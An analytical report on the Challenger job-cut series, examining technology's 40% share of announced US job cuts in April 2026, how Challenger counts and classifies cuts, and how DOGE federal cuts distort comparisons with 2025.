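# Technology's Share of US Job Cuts in the April 2026 Challenger Report

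## What does the Challenger report count as a job cut?

The Challenger report is a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes it, usually shortly before the government's employment figures. On 7 May 2026 the firm reported 83,387 cuts for April. Technology companies accounted for 33,361 of them, or 40% (CME Group, 2026). Technology companies had announced 85,411 cuts since the start of the year, a third more than in the same four months of 2025, while announced cuts in the whole economy had halved.

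An *announced job cut* is a planned staff reduction that an employer has made public and Challenger has counted, whether or not anyone has left yet. The 40% is the *technology share*, which is technology's announced cuts divided by all announced cuts in the same period. The 85,411 is a *year-to-date* figure, the total from 1 January to the end of the month in question.

### The firm and its series

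James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961 and found little help for people in his position. In 1966 he founded what Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us* describes as the first outplacement business in the United States. Employers buy outplacement to help the people they let go find new work. The firm helps people ranging from departing executives to workers at every level who lose their jobs in downsizings, according to the profile of its chief executive, John Challenger (2017), that accompanies his testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its monthly count of job cuts is also good publicity for a service it sells to companies that are cutting jobs. Statistical Ideas (2014), a blog by a former trader, praised the firm's systematic collecting but warned that a table built from "anecdotal company news" can mislead about the economy as a whole.

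Challenger, Gray & Christmas began reporting job cut announcements in 1989, according to its *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025). The record month is still April 2020, with 671,129 cuts. Annual totals range from 111,285 in 1989 to 2,304,755 in 2020. The oldest figures may be less reliable. The first quarter of 1989 has only 9,850 cuts, fewer than a single large employer may now announce at once, perhaps because the firm was still building up its coverage. The 1992 total is an estimate of exactly 500,000, and that year's third and fourth quarters differ by one job.

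Each month Challenger sorts the same cuts by industry, state and reason. All three tables in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) total 52,881, so each cut is counted once in each table. The state is where the layoff happens or where the company has its headquarters, depending on which the announcement gives. The *stated reason* is the single cause Challenger assigns to a cut, based on what the employer says. The August table of reasons had 26 headings, and the firm adds new ones as needed, such as "Cattle Shortage", which accounted for 2,500 cuts.

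An *AI-attributed cut* is one that Challenger has filed under "Artificial Intelligence", a reason it has tracked since 2023. The classification depends largely on how the employer describes the cut. A company that cuts staff to pay for *capital expenditure* (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) might call the move restructuring, cost-cutting or a turn to AI, and Challenger could file it under any of the three.

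The largest category of job cuts in 2025 was the *DOGE cuts*, the reductions early that year in the federal workforce and its contractors, which Challenger filed under the Department of Government Efficiency. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for December 2025 lists 293,753 of them among the year's 1,206,374 cuts. Comparisons of 2026 with 2025 therefore have a large *base effect*, a change in the growth rate caused by an unusual figure in the earlier period rather than the present one.

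### From announcement to number

Challenger's monthly reports have no section on method, so a reader has to piece the rules together from footnotes and worked cases.

The process starts with a public source, usually the company's own statement. The source can also be a regulatory filing, such as Dell's annual filing in March 2026, or a notice from someone else. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes how the firm handled 12 nursing posts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, based on a union press release and a news article. There is evidently no minimum size.

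To count a layoff, Challenger, Gray & Christmas also needs to know how many jobs were cut. Its *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) mentioned the layoffs Oracle reportedly began in late March 2026 but added that the company had released no total. A big layoff can stay out of the count, or enter it late, because the employer doesn't disclose its size.

Challenger then counts the cuts in the month they are announced. They can include voluntary departures. Up to March 2026, a note under the summary table explained that some reductions were early retirements or other inducements to leave, and Challenger lists "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" as a reason for 10,419 cuts from January to August 2026. By July, Challenger had replaced that note with one stating that it "records the announced figure" when a plan gives a range or runs over several years. The new note doesn't specify which end of a range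 Challenger uses.

One test case is Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, which told investors on 19 November 2026 that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). The affected parts of the company employ 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), so the plan would cut 10,400 to 15,600 jobs.

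For that same November, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) listed 16,807 cuts in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. Ohio had averaged about 1,200 a month from January to July. Challenger most likely took the top of Procter & Gamble's worldwide range and entered all of it at once. If so, a factory job abroad that may disappear in 2029 was counted as an Ohio job cut in November 2026. The series covers US-based employers, so it can include jobs outside the US.

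Challenger does not appear to remove planned cuts that companies later shrink or drop, since its monthly totals for January to October 2025 are identical in the November 2025 and September 2026 tables. It does correct its own errors. In January 2026, it withdrew a comparison that had compared eleven months of 2025 with all of 2024.

The firm also does not adjust its figures for seasonal patterns. From 1989 to 2025 the first quarter averaged 207,756 cuts and the third 176,025, so it is better to compare a month with the same month a year earlier than with the month before. The seasonal pattern has also changed over time. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) reports that the last three months of the year averaged 74,733 cuts a month between 2003 and 2013 but only 42,927 in the following decade, as companies grew wary of announcing layoffs before the holidays.

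A high monthly total may also reflect cuts at many employers or a large cut at just one. Challenger tracked roughly 350 separate plans in March 2025, when announced cuts came to 275,240, and nearly 450 in October 2025, when they came to 153,074. Wallace (2026), in *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009*, traced about 40% of January 2026's cuts to two companies, UPS and Amazon.

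### How others describe it

Some secondary accounts of the series are wrong about its source. Econoday, the data firm that supplies the description in CME Group's calendar, attributes the count to "mass layoff data from state departments of labor" and calls it "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report". State labour departments do receive *WARN notices*, the advance notices of mass layoffs that US law requires larger employers to file, and Challenger may well draw on them. But they cannot be the whole basis of a count that includes a dozen nurses and a figure from Dell's accounts. The count is even further from jobless claims, because people usually apply for unemployment benefit after losing a job, while the count includes a Procter & Gamble post that will not go until 2030.

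Econoday is more reliable on what the number leaves out. It warns that the count does not separate imminent cuts from distant ones, or layoffs from attrition. It also warns that a cut may be an unfilled vacancy and that some cuts never take place. Econoday says that jobs eliminated in small batches do not count, but the Montefiore case shows that they do if someone publicises them.

A made-up company shows how far the various measures can diverge. It has 1,000 employees and announces that it will cut 100 jobs:

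- 20 of the jobs are vacancies that it stops trying to fill.
- 30 go through *attrition*: people resign or retire and the company does not replace them.
- 10 go through a *voluntary buyout*, an offer of money to employees who agree to leave.
- 40 go through layoffs, in which the company dismisses people because it no longer wants the post filled.

Meanwhile, the company hires 60 people for other work. Challenger counts 100 cuts, all in the month of the announcement. The company has laid off 40 people. In total, 80 people have left the payroll and 60 have joined, so employment has fallen by 20. *JOLTS*, the US government's monthly survey of job openings, hires, layoffs and other separations, is designed to count the 40 layoffs and the 60 hires in the months when they happen. All of these figures are correct, but a headline reporting "100 jobs lost" would be wrong.

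### Thirty industries and an employer that moved

Challenger divides employers into 30 industries, from Aerospace/Defense to Warehousing, and briefly describes a few of them. Services, for instance, covers companies that support other businesses, such as cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms, and Entertainment/Leisure includes bars, restaurants and hotels. The monthly reports don't define Technology. They list it separately from FinTech, Electronics and Telecommunications, but readers have to guess where Challenger draws the line. Challenger recorded no FinTech cuts in July 2026, although Visa, a payments network that might be classed as FinTech, announced a 7% reduction that month.

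Because there is no published rule, the only way to judge how cuts are filed is to follow a large employer through the tables. The parcel carrier UPS is a convenient example because its plans are big enough to stand out. In April 2025, it expected to cut about 20,000 operational positions during the year, as quoted in FleetOwner's *UPS to cut 20,000 jobs, close over 70 facilities*. A larger plan followed in late October. Discussing October's layoffs in early November, John Challenger cited "48,000 from UPS" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A plan to cut another 30,000 jobs came in January 2026.

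| Month | UPS's announced plan | All Warehousing cuts | All Transportation cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 22,050 | at most 4,402 |
| October 2025 | 48,000 | 47,878 | 215 |
| January 2026 | 30,000 | 2,339 | 31,243 |

The Warehousing figure for April 2025 is from CME Group (2025). The Transportation figure beside it is the sector's total for April, May and June together, which is too small to include the UPS plan. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for January 2026 explicitly names UPS as the main cause of that month's Transportation total. The state tables are also consistent with this, since Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, had 46,710 cuts in October and 31,415 in January.

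Challenger filed UPS under Warehousing in 2025 and under Transportation in 2026, and it did not move the earlier cuts. This distorts the year-on-year change in job cuts for both sectors. Blumenfeld put Transportation cuts through November 2026 up 172% on the year before and Warehousing cuts down 77%. Without UPS's 30,000 cuts, the Transportation total is about 15,700, some 7% below the previous year. The combined total for the two sectors, which doesn't depend on where UPS is filed, fell 39%, close to the 41% fall in the economy as a whole. In August, Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed the rise in Transportation to "elevated costs and shifting trade conditions", but most of it comes from counting UPS in that sector.

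Challenger may well have counted about 20,000 UPS cuts twice in its 2025 figures. The 48,000 was a total for the year, including about 34,000 operational roles, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*. It probably included the 20,000 operational positions from April. But Challenger's October figures for Warehousing and Georgia are far too high for it to have added only the remaining 28,000, and it never reduced April's total.

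Amazon is the Technology employer whose classification most needs checking, because it sells goods and runs warehouses as well as renting out computing power. Challenger counted Amazon's 16,000 job cuts of January 2026 under Technology. It cannot have counted the company's 14,000 corporate job cuts of October 2025 under Retail, because Retail's total for that month was 2,431. Challenger's recent classification of Amazon's job cuts therefore looks consistent.

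Challenger, Gray & Christmas almost certainly moved Amazon's seasonal hiring from Retail to Technology between 2024 and 2025. Amazon announced 250,000 seasonal hires in both years. Technology's hiring plans came to 250,466 in October 2025, so the firm must have counted Amazon's seasonal hires there. It must have counted them elsewhere in 2024, because Technology's plans for the first ten months of that year totaled only 14,059, while Retail's totaled 535,960. The totals don't show whether Amazon's job cuts also changed category. If they did, part of any rise in technology cuts since 2024 comes from the reclassification.

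## How large was technology's share in April 2026, and how unusual was it?

Technology's 40% share of the job cuts announced in April 2026 was high but not a record. Its share was higher in at least four of the 41 months from November 2022 through March 2026, including November 2022, when technology accounted for more than two-thirds of all cuts.

In April, technology announced more cuts than the next seven industries combined. Government was second with 9,149 cuts, followed by warehousing with 5,743 and services with 4,110, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The table compares April with March, using the industry tables in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026) and *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026).

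| Industry | March 2026 | April 2026 | Change | Share of April cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 18,720 | 33,361 | +14,641 | 40.0% |
| Government | 1,127 | 9,149 | +8,022 | 11.0% |
| Warehousing | 1,131 | 5,743 | +4,612 | 6.9% |
| Services | 2,543 | 4,110 | +1,567 | 4.9% |
| Education | 5,258 | 3,793 | −1,465 | 4.5% |
| Health Care/Products | 4,292 | 3,642 | −650 | 4.4% |
| Consumer Products | 2,508 | 3,329 | +821 | 4.0% |
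| Food | 1,505 | 2,759 | +1,254 | 3.3% |
| Automotive | 3,160 | 2,712 | −448 | 3.3% |
| Non-Profit | 513 | 2,670 | +2,157 | 3.2% |
| Other 20 industries | 19,863 | 12,119 | −7,744 | 14.5% |
| All industries | 60,620 | 83,387 | +22,767 | 100% |

### The rise from March to April

Announced cuts rose by 22,767, or 38%, from March to April. Technology accounted for 14,641 of the increase and government for 8,022. The combined total for the other 28 industries rose by only 104, from 40,773 to 40,877.

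Cuts in many of those 28 individual industries changed a lot. Warehousing cuts rose by 4,612, while pharmaceutical cuts fell by 4,294 and financial cuts by 3,778. Cuts rose in fourteen industries, by 14,363 in total, and fell in thirteen, by 14,259. Legal had no cuts in either month. The two totals are so close partly by luck, but job cuts did not rise broadly across industries in April.

The government cuts were probably mostly federal. Subtracting March's state table from April's gives 8,768 cuts in the District of Columbia in April, and about 6,000 of those would remain even if all of that month's non-profit cuts were in the District. Government cuts were the highest since March 2025, when the DOGE cuts peaked.

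Technology accounted for 44.9% of April's cuts outside government. This figure is better for comparing technology with other private employers, because government cuts follow political decisions more than business conditions. Excluding government made a much bigger difference in March 2025, when government announced 216,915 cuts. Technology companies announced 15,055 that month, which was 5.5% of all cuts but 25.8% of those outside government.

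### The climb since January

The technology share rose in every month from January to April. Challenger's March table doesn't list January, but subtracting the February and March cuts from the first-quarter total gives 22,291 technology cuts in January.

| Month in 2026 | Technology cuts | All cuts | Technology share | Share with Electronics, Telecommunications and FinTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
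| January | 22,291 | 108,435 | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| February | 11,039 | 48,307 | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| March | 18,720 | 60,620 | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| April | 33,361 | 83,387 | 40.0% | 40.9% |

Technology cuts halved in February, and technology's share of all cuts rose only because cuts elsewhere fell even faster. January's share was low largely because UPS planned to cut 30,000 jobs. Without that plan, it would have been 28.4%, higher than February's. The real increase in share came from February to April, when technology cuts tripled and all other cuts rose by about a third.

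The last column shows the share when electronics, telecommunications and FinTech companies are counted as part of the Technology sector. In April this adds less than one percentage point, because electronics companies announced 319 cuts, telecommunications companies 412 and FinTech companies none. In March the three industries announced 2,240 cuts, enough to add almost four points. The share therefore rose by about six points from March to April on this wider definition, compared with nine on Challenger's.

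Some technology employers could also be classified in less obvious industries, such as an outsourcing firm in Services or an online shop in Retail. Even if every April cut in those two industries were also counted as technology, the share would reach only 47%.

An error in the other direction could be larger. If Challenger had classified one 10,000-job plan under an industry other than Technology, the April share would have been 28%. Monthly shares therefore depend heavily on how Challenger classifies a few big employers.

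### Earlier peaks

The table sets April 2026 beside other months with many technology cuts, and beside April 2025.

| Month | Technology cuts | All cuts | Technology share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 52,771 | 76,835 | 68.7% |
| December 2022 | 16,193 | 43,651 | 37.1% |
| January 2023 | 41,829 | 102,943 | 40.6% |
| February 2023 | 21,387 | 77,770 | 27.5% |
| March 2023 | 39,175 | 89,703 | 43.7% |
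| August 2024 | 39,563 | 75,891 | 52.1% |
| April 2025 | 27,021 | 105,441 | 25.6% |
| April 2026 | 33,361 | 83,387 | 40.0% |

November 2022 had the most technology cuts of any month since the firm's detailed industry data begin in 2000, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November 2022* (2022). CME Group (2023) attributed the surge mainly to big changes at Twitter and Meta. Technology's share was even higher because other industries announced only about 24,000 cuts that month, less than half as many as in April 2026.

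Technology's share of job cuts can swing widely from month to month. In 2023 it fell from 40.6% in January to 27.5% in February, then rose to 43.7% in March. A single month at 40% is therefore weak evidence that technology's place in the job market has changed. The January share divides the technology figure in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Surge in August 2024* (2024) by the total in the firm's *Job Cuts Jump in March 2024 to Highest Total Since January 2023* (2024). The March figures are from CME Group (2023), and February's technology cuts are the quarter's technology total minus the January and March figures.

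Technology's share of cuts varies less by quarter than by month. Technology companies announced 102,391 of the 270,416 cuts in the first quarter of 2023, or 38%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Rise 15% in March 2023* (2023). In the first quarter of 2026 they announced 52,050 of 217,362, or 24%. With April included, their share for 2026 rose to 28.4%. Their 85,411 cuts from January through April were the most for those months since 2023, but a quarter below that year's 113,944.

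Annual shares are lower still. Technology accounted for 27% of announced cuts in 2022 and 23% in 2023, based on the sector's totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2024). Its share was 18% in 2024, based on figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Rise 5.5% Over Last Year* (2025), even though it reached 52% that August. Compared with these annual shares, technology's share in the first four months of 2026 was high, but not far above the 2022 level.

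A year earlier, in April 2025, technology accounted for 25.6% of announced cuts and warehousing for 20.9%, according to CME Group. Over the following year, technology's monthly cuts rose by 6,340, or 23%, while cuts in all other industries combined fell by 36%. If the other industries had announced as many cuts as in April 2025, technology's share in April 2026 would have been just under 30%. Most of the rise from 25.6% to 40.0% therefore came from fewer cuts elsewhere. A drop in DOGE cuts explains little of this, since government announced only 2,782 cuts in April 2025.

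If Challenger moved Amazon's job cuts into Technology along with the company's seasonal hiring, some earlier shares would be higher under the current classification, and April 2026 would be less unusual than it appears in the table.

CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) and JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026) both misreport April's total as 88,387 instead of 83,387. Both articles put the 21,490 AI-attributed cuts at 26% of the total, which is correct for 83,387 but not for 88,387. Using the wrong total would make technology's share 37.7%.

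NBC Miami (2024) reported 41,829 technology cuts for August 2024. That is the figure for January 2023, which appears in Challenger's release just before the correct August number. CME Group printed 52,711 instead of 52,771 for November 2022, although its percentage was right.

### The dot-com years

Technology companies announced 168,395 job cuts in 2001 and 131,294 in 2002, after the collapse of the dot-com boom. Employers across the economy announced 1,956,876 cuts in 2001 and 1,466,823 in 2002, so technology's share was only about 9% in both years. On these figures, its share in April 2026 was more than four times as large as during the dot-com bust.

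That comparison is misleading because the figures Challenger now gives for Technology in 2001 and 2002 were originally its figures for computer companies. eWeek's *A (Dim) Light at End of Tunnel for IT Job Losses* listed the 168,395 cuts of 2001 as "computer-related", and UPI (2003) attributed the 131,294 cuts of 2002 to the "computer industry". Telecommunications was a separate industry and had far more cuts, with 317,777 in 2001 and 268,857 in 2002. Electronics companies announced another 153,432 in 2001, according to CBS News.

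Challenger also published a broad high-tech total, covering telecommunications, computers, electronics and e-commerce. E-Commerce Times' *Tech Job Cuts Down in 2002* reports this total as 695,581 cuts in 2001 and 468,161 in 2002. A Challenger release quoted in eWeek's *More Bad News* gives the sum for the two years, 1,163,742 "tech-sector" job cuts. That is almost four times the 299,689 that the firm's later reports give for Technology.

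| Period | Technology only | Broad high-tech group |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| 2002 | 9.0% | 31.9% |
| January to April 2026 | 28.4% | 30.4% |

For 2026, the broad group is Technology, Electronics, Telecommunications and FinTech. The match isn't exact because Challenger no longer lists e-commerce separately. The broad group still gives a fairer comparison than the first column, because much of the dot-com bust took place in telecommunications and today's Technology sector probably includes internet companies that would not have counted as computer companies in 2001.

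On the broad definition, technology's share of job cuts in the first four months of 2026 was slightly lower than in either dot-com year, 2001 or 2002. April's share, 40.9%, was above both annual averages, but some single months in those years must have been above them too. The share is known for October 2002, when the broad group made up a third of all cuts, according to Datamation's *Harsh Fall High Tech Layoffs Soar in October*.

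The scale was also very different. The broad group averaged about 58,000 cuts a month throughout 2001, compared with 34,092 in April 2026.

### Compared with technology's share of jobs

Technology's 40% share of announced job cuts was about ten times its share of US employment. The best available estimate of technology employment comes from CompTIA, an organisation that trains and certifies IT workers. Its *State of the Tech Workforce* (2026) estimates that the industry employed 6.1 million people in the United States in 2025. This covers everyone who works for a technology company, including sales and finance staff, which suits the Challenger count because Challenger also classifies cuts by employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts all US payroll jobs outside farming at 158.8 million in April 2026, so technology's share of employment was about 3.8%.

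The ratio depends a good deal on the definition:

| Definition of technology employment | Jobs | Share of US payroll jobs | Technology's share of cuts divided by its share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's "information" sector | 2.8 million | 1.8% | 23 |
| Software, computing services and computer makers | 4.0 million | 2.5% | 16 |
| CompTIA's technology industry | 6.1 million | 3.8% | 10 |
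| CompTIA's "net tech employment" | 9.6 million | 6.0% | 7 |

The first definition is a poor match. The information sector includes film studios, broadcasters and phone companies but leaves out most IT services firms.

The second count is closer to Challenger's definition of the sector, since it excludes telecommunications and most electronics. It adds the IT services jobs in CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) to the jobs in four industries from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026): publishing, computing infrastructure, web search and related services, and computer manufacturing. Publishing includes newspapers and books as well as software, so 4.0 million is somewhat too high and the ratio of 16 is somewhat too low.

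The last definition is too wide because it includes technical staff in every other industry. For example, it includes a bank's programmers, but Challenger would count a bank's job cuts under Financial.

If technology companies employ 6.1 million people, as CompTIA estimates, they announced about 55 job cuts in April for every 10,000 employees. All other employers announced about 3 per 10,000. Technology workers were therefore much more exposed to announced cuts than other workers, but the April plans still covered only about half of one percent of the industry's jobs.

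The real gap is probably smaller. Challenger's count can include jobs abroad, and big technology companies often have large foreign workforces that the US employment figures leave out. Challenger also files a whole company under one industry, whereas the government classifies each workplace by what it does. An Amazon warehouse therefore counts as warehousing in the employment figures, even though Amazon's job cuts go under Technology. This difference in classification can't explain most of the gap, however. Even if every warehousing and storage job counted as a technology job, the sector would have 5% of US employment, and its share of April's cuts would be eight times as large.

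April was also an unusually heavy month for job cuts. Across January to April 2026, technology's share of announced cuts was about seven times its share of jobs.

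## Had layoffs fallen by a half or by a tenth since 2025?

Announced job cuts fell by half between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, but by a tenth outside government. Both figures are correct, and both circulated in May 2026 as the change in layoffs.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported the 50% fall, from 602,493 cuts to 300,749. The 10% fall appears in Business Report's *AI isn’t crushing the labor market* (2026), a Baton Rouge publication's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Challenger's own industry figures explain the gap:

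| January to April | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50.1% |
| Government | 282,227 | 11,419 | −96.0% |
| All except government | 320,266 | 289,330 | −9.7% |
| Technology | 64,118 | 85,411 | +33.2% |
| All except government and technology | 256,148 | 203,919 | −20.4% |

The Journal's 10% matches the third row, so it almost certainly excludes government cuts. The summary doesn't mention this, although it attributes the cuts to "companies". It also gives the 2026 total as "roughly 300,000", which is closer to the figure with government included. Applying the 10% drop to that total would imply about 334,000 announced cuts in early 2025, when the real number was over 600,000. CME Group published the totals for both years without government and described the underlying pace as similar.

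Government accounts for 270,808 of the overall fall of 301,744, or 90%.

### The federal cuts of early 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a Trump administration initiative to shrink the federal government. HR Brew (2025) describes it as a task force led by Elon Musk that organised mass firings at agencies including USAID (the foreign aid agency), Health and Human Services and the Education Department.

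February and March accounted for 95% of the DOGE cuts in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total* (2025) counted 63,583 in February and 216,670 in March, affecting federal workers and contractors at 27 agencies. In April there were only 2,919.

Government announced 216,915 job cuts in March 2025, 79% of that month's total. Andrew Challenger, the firm's workplace expert, said March would "have otherwise been a fairly quiet month for layoffs". Government's highest monthly figure before 2025 was 54,182, in September 2011, when the US Army planned to cut 50,000 positions. From 2021 through 2023, government announced 15,584 cuts in total.

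The text of the March 2025 release gives 216,215 government cuts, and HR Brew repeated that number. It is probably a typo for 216,915, because the industries in Challenger's later table add up to the month's total of 275,240 only if the government figure is 216,915.

Bloomberg Government's *DOGE-Related Plans to Cut Jobs Top 280,000 in Challenger Report* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether all the announced cuts would lead to job losses. Challenger found that agencies had rescinded 3,972 federal cuts by the end of March, but it added these to its count of hiring plans instead of subtracting them from the job cuts. Fortune (2025) later wrote that DOGE had shrunk public-sector employment by more than 290,000 jobs, a figure that treats every planned cut as completed and every contractor as a public employee.

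The count also leaves out some dismissals. The administration tried to dismiss tens of thousands of probationary employees, most of them recent hires, and court filings showed that agencies recalled 24,000. Challenger did not count these dismissals as a group, though it may have included some through the plans of individual agencies.

### The base effect month by month

The base effect is clearest in March. Announced cuts in March 2026 were 25% higher than in February but 78% lower than in March 2025. Outside government, they were 2% higher than a year earlier.

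| Period | All cuts, 2025 | All cuts, 2026 | Change | Without government, 2025 | Without government, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 221,812 | 156,742 | −29% | 159,282 | 155,599 | −2% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% | 58,325 | 59,493 | +2% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% | 102,659 | 74,238 | −28% |
| January to April | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50% | 320,266 | 289,330 | −10% |

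Through March, cuts outside government were down only 1%. This fits Andy Challenger's remark in the March 2026 Challenger, Gray & Christmas report that cuts were "closely following the pattern of 2025" apart from the wave of federal cuts. About 92% of the four-month fall outside government came in April.

investingLive (2026) wrote that April's drop from 105,441 "owes much to the DOGE initiative". But even with the knock-on cuts at organisations that lost federal money, DOGE accounted for only about 5,400 cuts in April 2025, against a fall of 22,054. Government cuts actually rose between the two Aprils, which is why leaving them out makes the fall larger.

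UPS was a bigger factor. The April 2025 total included its plan to cut 20,000 jobs, and without that plan April's fall outside government would have been 10% instead of 28%. Over the four months, UPS has the opposite effect because it announced a larger cut of 30,000 jobs in January 2026. Leaving UPS out of both years changes the four-month fall from 10% to 14%.

The DOGE cuts also distorted the comparison between 2024 and 2025. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, announced cuts in January to April 2025 were 87% higher than in the same months of 2024, but 12% higher outside government. Federal cuts made the total rise sharply in 2025 and fall sharply in 2026, while cuts by other employers rose moderately and then fell back.

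The distortion affects the year-to-date figures all year, but it shrinks as more months are added. DOGE cuts made up 47% of the total for January to April 2025 and 24% for the full year. Comparing single months avoids most of the distortion from April onward.

### Other ways to remove DOGE

Leaving out government removes the DOGE cuts filed under government, but also the 11,419 cuts that federal, state and local government announced in early 2026. It keeps the DOGE-related cuts that Challenger filed under other industries, such as Non-Profit.

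A narrower correction removes only the cuts that Challenger attributed to DOGE. In the first four months of 2025, the firm recorded 283,172 cuts under "DOGE Actions" and another 6,945 under "DOGE Downstream Impact", the latter mainly at non-profits and educational organisations that lost federal funding. Without these cuts, the total for those months is 312,376. The same months of 2026 had only 826 such cuts, all downstream, and the total without them is 299,923, a fall of 4%.

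The 4% figure is closer to how much job cuts would have changed across the whole economy without DOGE, if Challenger applied the DOGE label consistently in both years. The 10% figure is better for tracking job cuts by companies and other employers outside government.

Another option is to compare 2026 with 2024. Employers outside government announced 289,330 cuts in January to April 2026, 1% more than the 285,848 they announced in the same months of 2024. Government cuts were unusually high in 2024 as well, at 36,195, mostly because of plans for 24,000 cuts in the Army and 10,000 at Veterans Affairs. With government included, cuts in 2026 were 7% below 2024.

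### Which industries fell and which rose

Outside government and technology, cuts fell by 52,229. Fifteen industries announced fewer cuts than a year earlier, twelve announced more, and Legal had none in either period. The table lists the largest changes, based on January-to-April totals calculated by subtracting May's cuts from the January-to-May totals in the May 2026 report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

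| Industry | January to April 2025 | January to April 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64,319 | 10,065 | −54,254 | −84% |
| Warehousing | 30,057 | 10,512 | −19,545 | −65% |
| Services | 21,781 | 10,797 | −10,984 | −50% |
| Telecommunications | 10,135 | 1,754 | −8,381 | −83% |
| Consumer Products | 18,690 | 11,253 | −7,437 | −40% |
| Financial | 17,839 | 10,733 | −7,106 | −40% |
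| Pharmaceutical | 1,238 | 7,440 | +6,202 | +501% |
| Health Care/Products | 19,494 | 27,162 | +7,668 | +39% |
| Education | 7,243 | 15,260 | +8,017 | +111% |
| Technology | 64,118 | 85,411 | +21,293 | +33% |
| Transportation | 5,679 | 33,479 | +27,800 | +490% |
| Other 18 industries outside government | 59,673 | 65,464 | +5,791 | +10% |

Retail's fall alone is larger than the net fall outside government and technology. The remaining 27 industries together announced 1% more cuts than a year earlier, so the 20% fall does not mean most employers became less likely to cut jobs.

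Retail cuts also inflated the 2025 baseline. The 64,319 announced in early 2025 were four times the 16,232 of early 2024. Bankruptcies were probably a large part of this, since retailers announced 45,375 cuts in January and February 2025, and Challenger attributed 35,172 cuts across all industries to bankruptcy that February. In the first four months of 2026, it attributed only 3,251 to bankruptcy. Excluding both government and retail, cuts rose by 9%.

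That 9% is no better as a headline than the 10% fall. Retail bankruptcies are an ordinary part of business, and removing enough unusual items from one year can turn a fall into a rise. The case for leaving out government is stronger, because DOGE was a political programme and its cuts were several times larger than any the sector had announced before. Still, the result for retail shows that the 10% fall was not broad.

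The separate figures for warehousing and transportation are misleading because Challenger moved UPS from Warehousing to Transportation between the two periods. The two industries together announced 35,736 cuts in early 2025 and 43,991 in early 2026, a rise of 23%. Without the UPS plans, their combined cuts fell by 11%. UPS also accounts for most of the Transportation total that Challenger called the "highest Q1 total for the sector on record."

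The increases in health care and pharmaceuticals don't have this problem. Health care's 23,520 cuts in the first quarter of 2026 were also a first-quarter record, but only slightly above the 22,950 in 2023. Pharmaceutical cuts increased sixfold from a very low base, and 5,356 of the 7,440 came in March. Andy Challenger said drug companies typically lay people off when patents expire, but that new technology, competition and regulation were also disrupting the industry.

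### How much of technology's larger share came from technology?

Technology's share of all announced cuts rose from 10.6% in the first four months of 2025 to 28.4% in the same months of 2026. Much of that increase occurred because the federal DOGE cuts had swollen the 2025 total, which lowered technology's share that year. Excluding government cuts, technology's share rose 9.5 percentage points, from 20.0% to 29.5%.

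That smaller rise occurred because technology companies announced more cuts and other employers announced fewer. Changing one number at a time is one way to separate the two effects.

| Case | Technology cuts | Other cuts outside government | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2025 | 64,118 | 256,148 | 20.0% |
| Only technology changes | 85,411 | 256,148 | 25.0% |
| Only the others change | 64,118 | 203,919 | 23.9% |
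| Actual 2026 | 85,411 | 203,919 | 29.5% |

If technology changes first, its extra cuts add 5.0 points and the fall in cuts elsewhere adds the other 4.5. If the other industries change first, the fall in their cuts adds 3.9 points and technology's extra cuts add 5.6. The order matters because the same 21,293 extra technology cuts raise the share more when there are fewer cuts elsewhere. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two gives 5.3 points to technology and 4.2 to the other industries, so technology's increase explains a little over half of the rise.

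The result also depends on Challenger's narrow definition of technology. With electronics, telecommunications and FinTech included, cuts rose by only 13%, from 81,143 to 91,493, mainly because telecommunications companies announced far fewer cuts. This wider group's share of cuts outside government rose by 6.3 points, from 25.3% to 31.6%, compared with 9.5 points under the narrow definition.

The increase in technology cuts matters much more when 2026 is compared with 2024. Technology companies announced 47,436 cuts from January to April 2024, or 16.6% of all cuts outside government. In the same months of 2026, their cuts were 80% higher, while cuts by all other employers outside government were 14% lower. The increase in technology cuts explains 76% to 82% of the rise in technology's share over the two years, depending on which of the two changes is calculated first.

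Some of that increase could come from reclassification, if Challenger moved Amazon's job cuts into Technology after 2024. But even without the 16,000 cuts that Amazon announced in January 2026, Technology's total would be 46% higher than in 2024.

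## Which companies stand behind the figure?

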